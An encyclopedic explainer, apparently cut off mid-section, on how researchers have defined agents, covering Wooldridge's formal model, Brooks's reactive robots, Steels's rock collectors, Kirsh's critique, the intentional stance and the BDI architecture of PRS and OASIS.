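# What counts as an agent: reactive, cognitive and rational agents in robotics, software engineering and AI

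## Agents, environments and why the word needs a definition

In computer science and robotics, an agent in the broadest sense is anything that takes in information from its environment and acts on that environment. The environment may be physical, such as a room, a road or the surface of Mars, or digital, such as an operating system or the web. Researchers have applied the word to thermostats, mobile robots, programs that watch for new email, air-traffic control software and, in the 2020s, large language models that operate software tools. Most of them wanted the word to have a narrower meaning, but they differed on how to narrow it.

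Researchers have long disagreed about what an agent is. *Intelligent agents*, a survey by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), reports a remark that the computer scientist Carl Hewitt made at a workshop on distributed AI. Hewitt said that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses people who work on AI. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) identifies a 1973 paper by Hewitt and two colleagues as the first indexed publication to use the term. That paper described an "actor", a unit of computation, as an active agent that plays a role according to a script.

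Wooldridge and Jennings were not sure that the disagreement did any harm, since people who are building useful applications can do without a common definition. But they also saw a danger that "agent" would become a "noise" term that people use and misuse until it confuses researchers. Bent thinks this has now happened, and cites two papers from one prominent AI conference that both have "agent" in the title. The agents in one paper are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other are controllers that learn by trial and error to play hide and seek. A benchmark that suits one kind of system may not measure anything of interest in the other.

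### What three fields wanted from the word

*Actions and Agents* (Alonso, 2014) describes classical planning programs, in which the programmer supplied a symbolic description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. The program then searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. In 1987 David Chapman proved results which implied that even refined versions of this method would be unusable under time pressure. Because a robot has to act before its surroundings change, some roboticists gave up the symbolic description and tied sensing directly to action.

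Software engineers wanted programs that could work together. Genesereth and Ketchpel (1994), in *Software Agents*, point out that different people write programs at different times and in different languages, so the interfaces rarely match. Their agents are components that exchange messages in a shared, expressive language, and can be as simple as subroutines. Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, considers larger systems, with too many parts for a designer to list all their interactions beforehand. For these systems, Jennings values components that can decide how to interact while the system is running.

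This also distinguishes agents from the "objects" of object-oriented programming. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a 1999 textbook on multi-agent systems, Wooldridge quotes a slogan for the difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." An object must run any of its public procedures when another object calls it, while an agent may refuse a request.

Wooldridge and Jennings point out that the whole field of AI can be defined as the attempt to construct agents that show some aspects of intelligent behaviour, although mainstream AI researchers gave little thought to putting such agents together until the mid to late 1980s. After that, researchers used the idea of an agent to connect perception, reasoning and learning, which had become separate specialities.

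These purposes partly conflict. A subroutine with the right message format meets Genesereth and Ketchpel's definition of an agent, but few roboticists would be interested in it. More would be interested in a robot that wanders a building, which doesn't meet the definition if it sends no messages.

### The loop between agent and environment

The fields do share a basic picture of an agent. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their AI textbook, call an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program uses strings of bits for both. The agent senses and acts repeatedly, and each action may change what it senses next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) still starts its account of AI agents from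 this definition, and gives fetching information from a website and clicking a button as examples of actions.

Wooldridge adds two conditions. An agent must be a computer system situated in some environment, and it must be able to act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. It is autonomous if it acts without intervention from people or other systems and controls its own internal state and behaviour. A thermostat qualifies, and so does xbiff, a small program that monitors a user's mailbox and changes a screen icon when there is unread mail. MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections, does not, because it got all its information from a user at a keyboard and gave its advice back to a person. Wooldridge calls such systems disembodied. But Russell and Norvig include a medical diagnosis system in their table of agents, with the patient's answers as its percepts and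 the patient and hospital as its environment. So people with similar definitions can disagree about very similar programs, depending on where they draw the boundary of the environment.

### Wooldridge's formal model

Wooldridge turns the picture into mathematics, which makes it possible to prove a few things about what different kinds of agent can do. The model starts with a set of environment states, S = {s1, s2, …}, and a set of actions open to the agent, A = {a1, a2, …}. At any moment the environment is in one of the states. Its behaviour is a function

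env : S × A → ℘(S)

where ℘(S) stands for the set of all subsets of S. The function takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the set of states that could come next. If that set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic. For a thermostat it often has more: switching on the heating usually warms a cold room, but if someone has left the door open the room may stay cold.

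Running the agent in the environment produces a history, an alternating record of states and actions:

s0 –a0→ s1 –a1→ s2 –a2→ …

A standard agent is a function from the states it has met so far to an action,

action : S∗ → A

where S∗ is the set of all sequences of states. A history is possible for a given agent and environment if every action in it is the one that the agent's function gives for the states up to that point, and every new state is one that env allows. The set of all possible histories is the agent's characteristic behaviour in that environment. If a nuclear reactor does not blow up in any history of its controller, then "does not blow up" is an invariant property of the pair. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same set of histories in every environment.

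A purely reactive agent takes no account of the past. Its function is

action : S → A

from one state, the present one, to an action. Computer scientists still use the idea under other names: *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls an agent "memoryless" if its choice depends only on the last observation.

Every purely reactive agent has an equivalent standard agent, but some standard agents have no purely reactive equivalent. Wooldridge leaves the proofs as exercises. To prove the first claim, we can construct a standard agent that receives the whole sequence of states but applies the reactive agent's rule only to the last one. The two agents choose the same action at every step, so their histories match in every environment.

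Some agents have no purely reactive equivalent. One example is a thermostat that turns the heater on only at the second "too cold" in a row. In a room that stays cold, its history is "too cold, heater off, too cold, heater on". A purely reactive agent always responds to "too cold" with the same action, so it cannot produce this history. With two states and two actions, there are only four purely reactive agents, but there are six sequences of one or two states and therefore 2⁶ = 64 ways of assigning actions to them.

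### What the thermostat cannot distinguish

The definition so far assumes that the agent has direct access to the state of the environment, which real sensors do not provide. Wooldridge therefore splits the agent into a perception function, see : S → P, which maps each environment state to a percept, and an action function, action : P∗ → A, which now maps sequences of percepts to actions.

Suppose only two facts matter: whether the room temperature is OK and whether John Major is the British prime minister, as he was for much of the 1990s. The environment then has four possible states.

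| State | Temperature OK? | John Major prime minister? | Percept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | No | No | p1 (too cold) | heater on |
| s2 | No | Yes | p1 (too cold) | heater on |
| s3 | Yes | No | p2 (OK) | heater off |
| s4 | Yes | Yes | p2 (OK) | heater off |

The states s1 and s2 are different, but see(s1) = see(s2), so the thermostat cannot distinguish them. The same is true of s3 and s4. In general, the function see groups together states that produce the same percept, and the coarser the grouping, the weaker the agent's perception. Perception ranges from complete, when every state produces a different percept, to nonexistent, when all states produce the same one.

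A thermostat can't distinguish the situations within each group, but this is harmless because the right action is the same for all of them. Other agents may need different actions in situations that produce the same percept. Russell and Norvig describe a driver who is looking at the road ahead and not in the mirror. The driver's percept is the same whether the next lane is empty or has a car in it, but changing lanes is dangerous if a car is there. The driver needs to remember what the mirror last showed.

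### Agents with internal state

To represent memory the model gains a set of internal states, I, and a function that updates them:

next : I × P → I

action : I → A

The agent starts in an internal state i0. It observes the environment, which yields a percept, and combines the percept with i0 to form a new internal state. The action function picks an action based only on that new state. The agent performs the action, and the cycle starts again.

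An agent with memory can do no more than a standard agent with the same sensors, because its initial state i0 and the percepts it has received determine its internal state. Starting from i0, you can apply next once for each percept to work out the agent's current state, and hence what it will do. That calculation is a function from percept sequences to actions, which is a standard agent. To convert a standard agent into one with memory, let the internal state be the list of all percepts so far, let next add each new one to the end, and use the standard agent's own function to choose the action. The two kinds of agent are therefore equal in expressive power.

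The reverse conversion assumes unlimited memory, which no machine has, and the practical difference between the designs is enormous. Russell and Norvig estimate that a chess agent that looked up the right move for every percept sequence would need a table of about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. A compact program with some internal state can play without such a table.

The equivalence matters for the definition because it depends only on the agents' histories, and a gigantic lookup table could have exactly the same histories as a program that reasons about its surroundings. Russell and Norvig's later edition of *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the "agent function", which maps percept sequences to actions, from the "agent program", which is whatever inside the agent produces that mapping. If the word "agent" requires internal beliefs or plans, then deciding whether a system qualifies means looking at its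 program, although in practice limits on memory and speed make behaviour decent evidence of how a program works.

The basic form is still used for language-model agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent by a function of its history. This history includes the agent's earlier actions and rewards as well as its observations, and the function returns a probability for each action, whereas Wooldridge's returns a single action. The actions are now mostly pieces of text.

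### Five properties of environments

How much an agent needs inside it depends heavily on where it has to work. Wooldridge takes over from Russell and Norvig a list of five properties:

- An environment is accessible if the agent can obtain complete, accurate and up-to-date information about its state.
- It is deterministic if each action has a single guaranteed effect.
- It is episodic if the agent's work falls into separate episodes and its success in one has no bearing on the others, as in sorting mail.
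- It is static if nothing but the agent's own actions changes it.
- It is discrete if there is a fixed, finite number of actions and percepts.

Chess without a clock has all of these properties except being episodic, because each move affects the next. Taxi driving has none of them. Purely reactive designs are most likely to work in an accessible environment, where the agent does not need to keep any internal state to follow what is going on.

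The answers depend partly on the agent. Russell and Norvig note that poker is deterministic only for an agent that can keep track of the order of the cards. Li and colleagues use a longer list for the environments in which developers test and train language-model agents. It keeps observability, determinism and the discrete–continuous distinction, and adds others, such as whether one agent or several are at work. One of their examples is WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing. The agent sees only the browser tab in focus, or part of a page, and must rely on its history for the rest.

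### Where definitions part

Few people object to calling a taxi-driving robot an agent, but a thermostat is a harder case. Wooldridge counts it as an agent, though he grants that people are not used to thinking of thermostats that way. He reserves stricter requirements for "intelligent" agents, which must also respond to changes in time, take the initiative and interact with other agents.

Others want to exclude the thermostat, but it is hard to find a condition that excludes nothing else. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings found "autonomous rational action" too weak a test, because even a transistor can be consistently described that way. They also considered the "high-level" condition that Yoav Shoham had found in AI usage, under which an agent uses symbolic representations and perhaps explicit logical reasoning. That condition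 excludes transistors and thermostats, but it also excludes Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things without either. Bent would require an agent to pursue goals through multi-step planning and to keep a representation of its environment between interactions, neither of which a thermostat does.

The definitions to come differ on what must be inside the agent, how it must behave, and who judges it. Russell and Norvig leave the judging to outside observers, who set the performance measure used to score an agent's results. They also treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, so to them a pocket calculator is an agent if someone chooses to describe it as one. In the later edition, they concede that this description would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

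## Brooks's robots and the reactive agent

In late 1984 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began building mobile robots that had no symbolic model of the world and no conventional planner. They are the best-known examples of reactive agents, which act without such a model or planning, though they may keep some internal state. One of them could find a soda can and bring it back without reasoning, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that an agent has to reason.

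### The robots that Brooks rejected

At the time, most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot's control system should have three parts, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998). A sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world, a planning system used the model to work out what to do, and an execution system carried out the plan.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, describes three early robots that worked roughly like this: Shakey at the research institute SRI, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. Their computers were separate from the robots, so the researchers could use the largest ones they could get. The researchers had also partly arranged the surroundings to suit the robots. The robots were still extremely slow. Perception and building the model took most of the computing time, and planning took relatively little.

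Their surroundings also hardly changed. In some of Shakey's experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. For the CART, only the angle of the sun changed, and the moving shadows confused its position estimate so badly that it failed. Researchers had assumed they could solve the static case first and move on to changing environments later, but nobody extended these robots in that way.

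Wooldridge explains why slow reasoning is a problem. Suppose an agent starts reasoning at time t1 and reaches a conclusion at t2. Even if it has found the best action for the situation at t1, the situation may have changed by t2. He calls an agent "calculatively rational" if it always picks an action that was optimal when it began to decide. Calculative rationality is good enough only if the world changes more slowly than the agent thinks.

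### How the layers work

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided a robot's control system by behaviour. Older designs had separate modules for sensing, mapping, planning and so on, and the robot couldn't run until all of them existed. Brooks first built a complete control system, level 0, that only avoided contact with objects. Level 1 makes the robot wander without hitting anything, and level 2 makes it head for distant places that look reachable. He listed five more levels, ending with a robot that reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. The designer debugs each layer thoroughly, then leaves it alone and adds the next one on top. Brooks named this the subsumption architecture.

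Each layer is a small network of modules. Each module is a finite state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to its inputs. It also has some variables for storing data. The modules run in parallel, without a central controller or shared memory, and send each other short messages along fixed wires. An input holds only the latest message, so messages often get lost.

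A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. It can suppress a module's input, replacing the usual message with its own for a set period, or inhibit a module's output, blocking the module's messages for a set period without replacing them. The lower layer keeps running in both cases. If the higher layer is too slow to produce anything, the lower layer's messages get through again and the robot falls back on simpler behaviour.

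In level 0, one module turns the readings from a ring of twelve sonar sensors into a rough map of the obstacles around the robot. The Feelforce module treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to turn and move off. Meanwhile, the Collide module sends a halt signal whenever something is straight ahead, whether or not the robot is moving.

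Level 1 adds a Wander module and an Avoid module. Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid combines that heading with the force that Feelforce has already computed, so level 1 doesn't need its own obstacle detector. Avoid's result then suppresses Runaway's command at the input of the module that turns the robot.

### What Allen and Herbert did

Brooks tested this on a robot called Allen, about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall. Most of the computing ran on a separate machine linked to Allen by radio, although Brooks later insisted on putting all of it on board.

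With only level 0 running, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until someone came near. Two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds. With level 2 added, it usually headed for the most distant point in the room, using a sonar program in place of an unfinished vision system. When people walked in front of it, it went around them and still reached the point. Sometimes a sonar error put the goal on the far side of a wall, and Allen stopped where the goal's attraction roughly cancelled the wall's repulsion. Another module then detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal.

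Allen ran for several hours without hitting anything. The test was fairly gentle, and Brooks acknowledges in his 1986 paper that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

Herbert, the second robot, had to search for a soda can, grasp it and carry it back to where the robot had started. It kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours sent no messages to each other. Each behaviour was connected to sensors, and a fixed priority order determined which one controlled the motors.

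Without messages, the behaviours had to coordinate by sensing each other's effects on the robot and its surroundings. One of them used a laser scanner to find a can and drove the robot until its arm lined up with it. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and started to move the arm when the wheels stopped, without receiving any signal that a can was there. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed and the arm pulled back. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. To get home, Herbert followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door. It had one set of rules for when its fingers were apart and another for when they were around a can, so the position of its fingers served as its memory of whether it had picked one up.

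Brooks reports that Herbert reliably found cans in tens of trials, picked cans up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours. It did the whole task in one final demonstration, so there is much better evidence that it could do the separate parts than that it could reliably combine them. Part of the trouble was that the robot's chips came loose every fifteen minutes or less on average.

Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps, though it did neither. Behaviour alone is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an agent has plans.

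### Rock collectors on a distant planet

Steels gives a fuller example in *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*. A group of robots has to collect samples of a precious rock on a distant planet and bring them to a vehicle that will return to Earth. The rocks lie in clusters, but nobody knows where, and there is no detailed map. In Wooldridge's version, hills and valleys also prevent the robots from sending each other messages.

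Steels thought it was unrealistic to give each robot a logical model of the planet. Each robot would have needed a computer about as big as a powerful workstation, and no existing program could turn sensor readings into the logical description the robot was supposed to reason about.

Steels began with robots that wander at random, pick up any rock they come across, and drop it when they happen to reach the vehicle. This works because a random walk in a finite space eventually gets everywhere, but it can take a very long time. He simulated it with 100 rocks and between 8 and 256 robots. With more robots, the search for rocks went faster, but the average time to carry a rock back did not improve, because each loaded robot still had to find the vehicle by chance, by itself.

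To fix this, the vehicle sends out a radio signal that weakens with distance. A loaded robot gets home by moving in whatever direction the signal gets stronger, which Wooldridge calls travelling up the gradient. The robots also carry "radioactive crumbs" that they can drop, detect and pick up, an idea partly inspired by foraging ants. Wooldridge sets out the robot's whole program as a short list of rules:

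| Priority | Condition | Action without crumbs | Action with crumbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detects an obstacle | Change direction | Change direction |
| 2 | Carrying samples, at the base | Drop samples | Drop samples |
| 3 | Carrying samples, not at the base | Travel up the gradient | Drop 2 crumbs and travel up the gradient |
| 4 | Detects a sample | Pick it up | Pick it up |
| 5 | Senses crumbs | No rule | Pick up 1 crumb and travel down the gradient |
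| 6 | Always | Move randomly | Move randomly |

When several conditions hold at once, the robot follows the rule nearest the top of this table. Wooldridge calls the rules near the top the lowest layers, and in his version lower layers inhibit higher ones, whereas in Brooks's robots higher layers override lower ones. Wooldridge acknowledges that his version is a simplification.

When a robot first leaves the base, there are no crumbs on the ground and only rule 6 applies, so it moves randomly. When it comes to a boulder, rules 1 and 6 both apply, and it turns. Then it detects a rock and picks it up under rule 4. There may be more rocks nearby, but rule 3 now applies and outranks rule 4, so the robot leaves with the one it has. It drops two crumbs at each step on the way home, still turning to avoid obstacles, and puts down the rock at the base.

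The crumbs now lead back to the cluster. A second robot that finds them follows rule 5, moving away from the base and picking up one crumb at each point, which leaves one behind. If it finds a rock, it drops two more at each point on its way home, making three. If the rocks have run out, it has nothing to carry home, so it goes back to moving randomly and adds no crumbs. The next robot to follow the trail removes the remaining crumbs. The robots have shared where the rocks are, and later that the rocks are gone, without sending a message. Biologists call such indirect communication stigmergy, a term first used for the way termites build.

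According to Wooldridge, Steels showed that the crumbs give near-optimal performance in many situations. The robots need very little computing power, and losing one does little harm.

Wooldridge also works out how long the robot takes to choose an action. He defines a behaviour as a pair (c, a), where c is a set of percepts and a is an action. The behaviour fires when the current percept, see(s), is in c. An ordering ≺ ranks all the behaviours, and b1 ≺ b2 means b1 inhibits b2. The agent performs the action of the fired behaviour that no other fired behaviour inhibits.

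Choosing an action this way takes at most O(n²) time, where n is the number of behaviours or the number of percepts, whichever is larger. The agent first compares its percept with the condition of each behaviour, which takes at most n² comparisons because there are at most n behaviours with at most n percepts in each condition. It then compares each behaviour that fired with all the others that fired, which again takes at most n² comparisons. For the rock collectors, which have six rules, this second step takes at most 36. If a designer builds the rules into a circuit, the time is constant. An agent that proves theorems in first-order logic has no such bound and may never reach a decision.

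### The definition these robots carry

Brooks noted in 1991 that robots like his had no accepted name, and that some people called the whole robot an agent while others used the word for the parts inside it. His 1986 paper describes a control system as "a system of agents", so one can count both Herbert and its layers as agents.

Still, his work implies a fairly definite idea of what an agent is. An agent has to be situated, meaning that its present surroundings affect its behaviour directly, with no abstract description in between. Brooks's slogan for doing without a stored model was "The world is its own best model." An agent also has to be embodied, meaning that it has a physical body and its actions immediately change what it senses. Brooks thought intelligence came from the interaction of the robot's parts with each other and with the world, not from any one component, and that an observer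 could judge it only from the behaviour of the whole.

This excludes the mailbox program xbiff, which has no body, and any program that solves one abstract problem and then waits for the next. Shakey had a body, but it acted on its model of the room. The thermostat is harder to exclude, because it responds directly to its room. It differs from Herbert mainly in how much it can do. Brooks wanted robots that could work at human speed in ordinary offices, with people walking about and moving the furniture.

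Situated agents can represent things from their own point of view. Brooks's example is Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game. A traditional program would give each bee in the game its own symbol, such as Bee-27, and keep track of it. Pengi instead represents "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now", which may be a different bee from the one two minutes ago. That doesn't matter if the right response is the same for both. Pengi is also situated without being embodied, at least if a game counts as a world.

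Brooks gives two reasons for insisting on a body. Researchers who work in simulation can fool themselves about how realistic their simulated sensors are, and a physical robot makes this much harder. He also thought that symbols inside a system have no meaning unless something connects them to the physical world. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, disputes the need for a body and proposes operating systems and databases as real environments for testing complete agents. It also points out that software experiments need relatively little money and expertise. Testing agents in real software is a good answer to the worry about simulation, since an operating system that people use is not a simulation, but it does less to answer the worry about meaning.

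Brooks's robots are not purely reactive agents in the formal sense, in which the action depends only on the present state or percept. He says that a system like his is "not at all constrained to be purely reactive". One of Allen's modules added up the robot's movements to calculate how far it still had to go, and even Herbert kept three seconds of state. Wooldridge's rule-based version is purely reactive, because its action function takes only the current percept. The rock collectors fit this version as long as they can sense whether they are carrying a rock. So an objection to purely reactive agents may apply to the rock collectors but not to Allen.

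### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, asks how much of human activity could work this way. He reads Brooks as claiming that about 97% of it needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to recognise a property that several things share and to consider whether other things might have it too. Someone with the concept of red can see that an apple is red and wonder whether to paint a door red.

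Kirsh thinks perception alone can control a surprising amount of skilled behaviour. Even a jigsaw puzzle may need little else, because a player can see whether a piece fits, and a piece that fits will not cause trouble later. But this works only if the agent can perceive everything it needs for its next choice, and if no choice leaves it stuck later.

Many ordinary tasks are not like that. To make tea for guests, you have to know how many people are coming, put out enough cups, and arrange the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. A robot like Brooks's could do the pouring and stirring, but not the rest. Kirsh gives other examples, such as predicting what another person will do, preparing for a danger still out of sight, and taking advice. Advice is especially difficult because it often describes the world from no particular point of view, while a situated robot represents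 things in relation to itself.

Wooldridge raises a related problem. Agents with no model of their environment need enough information nearby to choose an acceptable action, and it is difficult to see how they could take more distant facts into account. Steels got around this by making the distant facts available locally. The radio signal gives the direction of the base wherever a robot is, and the crumbs mark the way to rocks it has never seen. But somebody has to supply the transmitter and crumbs, and Brooks tried hard not to alter the places where his own robots worked.

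### How far Brooks's answers go

*Intelligence Without Reason* does not cite Kirsh, but it responds to the complaint that these robots have no representations. Brooks says critics had misread him. He rejected the symbolic representations of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed partial models of the world that suit a particular task.

Brooks's main example is Toto, a robot by Maja Mataric that wandered around offices and built a map of landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each landmark in the map is a small group of finite state machines, linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activates the group for that place. The activation spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the group for Toto's current position, where it indicates the direction of the shortest path. Toto has no separate planner because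 the map itself computes the route. If several destinations are active at once, Toto goes to the nearest.

Toto shows that a robot built in Brooks's way can use information about places it can't currently sense. Kirsh last revised his article in January 1988, before Mataric's first paper on Toto appeared in 1990, so he could not have taken Toto into account. But he had already granted that Brooks's robots contain representations in a weak sense, because the messages on their wires vary with things in the world. His main point was about concepts, which an agent can combine in new ways and apply to new cases, and Toto does not settle it. The rest of Toto's control system cannot take the map apart and recombine the pieces, so it is hard to see how Toto could use the map to follow a stranger's directions.

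Learning raises a similar problem. Kirsh imagines a robot hand that recognises a Coke can by a streak of red and a shiny round surface. Those cues don't help it recognise a coffee cup, though picking one up is much the same task. Brooks could point to a six-legged robot that learned to walk. The behaviours on each leg learned when to become active from negative feedback provided by a switch on the robot's belly. The robot walked reliably after about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two altogether. But it was learning to coordinate behaviours it already had. Brooks says that nobody in his laboratory had got a robot to learn a new behaviour, and that an attempt using simulated evolution had failed.

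It is also hard to design a robot whose overall behaviour emerges from many small parts. Wooldridge says there is no principled method, only trial and error, and that with many layers the interactions become too complex to understand. Most of the effective agents he knew of had fewer than ten layers. Brooks largely accepted this. He listed the automatic design of behaviours for a given task as an open problem and did not expect progress on it soon.

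Brooks wrote that nobody yet knew whether his approach would scale up, but that the same was true of symbolic AI. His robots were getting more complicated. Allen had two motors and a handful of sonar sensors, while the latest walking robot had 23 actuators and over 150 sensors. But this was progress towards better insect-like robots, which Kirsh had never doubted Brooks could build.

Some researchers had begun to put a symbolic planner on top of a reactive system, so that the reactive part could deal with anything urgent. Brooks thought this only postponed the planner's limitations a little. He denied suggestions that he secretly agreed with the compromise and was exaggerating to win people over. He believed his approach could eventually account for all of human intelligence, and that thought and consciousness would emerge in complex enough robots without anyone programming them in. He accepted,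 though, that this was an empirical question.

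## The Procedural Reasoning System and agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Someone watching Herbert fetch a soda can might have said that the robot wanted a can and knew the way home, although it had no plan or map. Other researchers in the 1980s designed agents around such descriptions. Their best-known design is the BDI agent, which has beliefs, desires and intentions, usually stored in separate data structures. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), by Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, was the first BDI design to be implemented, according to *Planning Agents*. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues later called BDI perhaps the most widely known and studied model of agents that reason about what to do.

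### When to say that a machine believes something

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) gave an early defence of using mental words for machines. He imagines a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could use the laws of physics to trace the electricity through the machine. Dennett calls this the physical stance, which would work in principle but take far too long. The player could also study the program and assume that it runs as designed, which is the design stance. Finally, the player could take the intentional stance and assume that the computer has information about the board, has goals such as checkmate, and will make the best move it can.

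By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent could best predict the machine's moves by treating it as a clever player. These predictions can still fail if the program has a weakness that makes it miss the best move, or if the human can't work out what the best move is.

Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs. The player would make the same predictions by talking about its "information-store" and "goal-specifications" instead. The choice of stance is practical, so a person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradiction.

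In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) distinguishes between when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something and when it is useful. He holds that it is legitimate if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy applies this to a thermostat. In his description, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. He ascribes no opinion to it about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that the example is partly a provocation. But the description has some use because it fits many thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. It may also help someone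 repair a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, since the thermostat still "knows" that the room is cold.

A better example is a shared computer system that refuses to run somebody's program. It may believe that the user has just had a turn or has no computing time left. A technician can often test these explanations without understanding much of the code. The mental description would still be useful even with a full listing of the program, because the technician usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow.

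McCarthy also set conditions on which beliefs one may ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change for a good reason, and make the machine's behaviour look like a sensible way to reach its goals. One should also ascribe no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, so a stone that does nothing has no beliefs.

Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, uses a light switch to show that describing something as an agent can be legitimate without being useful. We can consistently describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham objects that this description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation.

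Wooldridge and Jennings use this to define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This definition excludes the light switch and includes the chess computer. But it also makes agency depend on what other descriptions are available, and much ordinary software may qualify. They point out that even someone with a complete technical description of a computer would not use that description to explain why a menu appears after a mouse click.

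### Why an agent needs intentions

Dennett's chess player can predict the computer's move from its information and goals alone, so it is unclear why an agent should also have intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that intentions have a separate role in reasoning and are not reducible to beliefs and desires.

Suppose you want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to paint the kitchen. You can have both desires even though you can't satisfy both. Once you decide on the beach, you have an intention, which affects your later reasoning in ways the desire alone didn't. You now have to work out how to get there, and you rule out conflicting options, such as lending your car to a friend that day. You also normally stick to the decision rather than comparing the beach with the kitchen again every hour.

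These features matter most to an agent that has little time to think. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed a design in which a major function of the agent's plans is to limit further reasoning. One part of the agent looks for ways to carry out its existing intentions, and another watches the environment for new opportunities. A filter then removes any option that conflicts with what the agent already intends, and the agent weighs only the options that remain. An option that looks important enough at first sight can override the filter.

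Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from an engineering problem. They consider a system that assigns landing times to aircraft. The wind changes unpredictably, and the system receives only occasional readings from some of the aircraft. No single reading describes the whole wind field, so the system has to store the information it gathers, which makes up its beliefs. It also has to represent its desires, which are its objectives and how important each one is, because it may not be able to land every aircraft on time and also get the most out of the runway.

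The system can now choose what to do, but conditions may change while it is choosing or afterwards. If it followed decision theory, the standard theory of how to choose between uncertain options, it would choose again after every change. This would use up time in which it could be acting, and conditions may change again during the calculation. A conventional program would finish whatever it had started, so it might keep following a plan that can no longer work. Rao and Georgeff's solution is for the system to store its chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only from time to time.

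Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this assumes the agent can instantly tell which changes might be significant. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its mind, but it may not know that until it has done the reasoning. In practice it needs a quick test, which will sometimes be wrong.

Some decision theorists doubted that an agent needs all three attitudes of belief, desire and intention, while some sociologists and researchers in distributed AI doubted that the three were enough. Rao and Georgeff argued that all three are necessary in domains like air traffic, but did not claim that they are sufficient.

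### The control loop

Rao and Georgeff express the design as a loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
repeat:
    list the options that the events in the queue suggest
    choose some of these options
    add them to the intentions
    carry out the next action, if an intention calls for one now
    add new outside events to the queue
    drop desires and intentions that have succeeded
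    drop desires and intentions that are now impossible
```

The agent also updates its beliefs after each observation. No program can run the most general version of this loop, because the agent would have to work out everything that follows logically from its beliefs. PRS and its successor, dMARS, make the loop practical with three restrictions.

The first restriction is on beliefs. The agent stores only simple facts about the present, such as an aircraft's current height, without any "if" or "or".

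The second is that the agent chooses its plans from a library that people wrote in advance. Each plan has a trigger, the event that brings it up for consideration, and a precondition, which must be true for the agent to use it. The body of the plan lists actions and subgoals. Because the agent selects plans instead of inventing them, it avoids the open-ended search that made classical planners slow.

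The third is that an intention is a stack of plans. When the agent reaches a subgoal, it finds a plan for that subgoal and puts it on top of the stack. When the agent finishes the top plan, it removes that plan and goes back to the one below. An agent may have several stacks at once, some waiting for a condition to come true.

A plan with a trigger and a precondition resembles one of the rules for the rock-collecting robots, except that it can have many steps instead of a single action. A PRS agent remembers which step it has reached.

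### How OASIS lands aircraft

Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995 with live radar data. It has one agent for each arriving aircraft and several agents with wider duties, including a sequencer that decides the landing order and one that models the wind. Up to seventy or eighty agents run at the same time.

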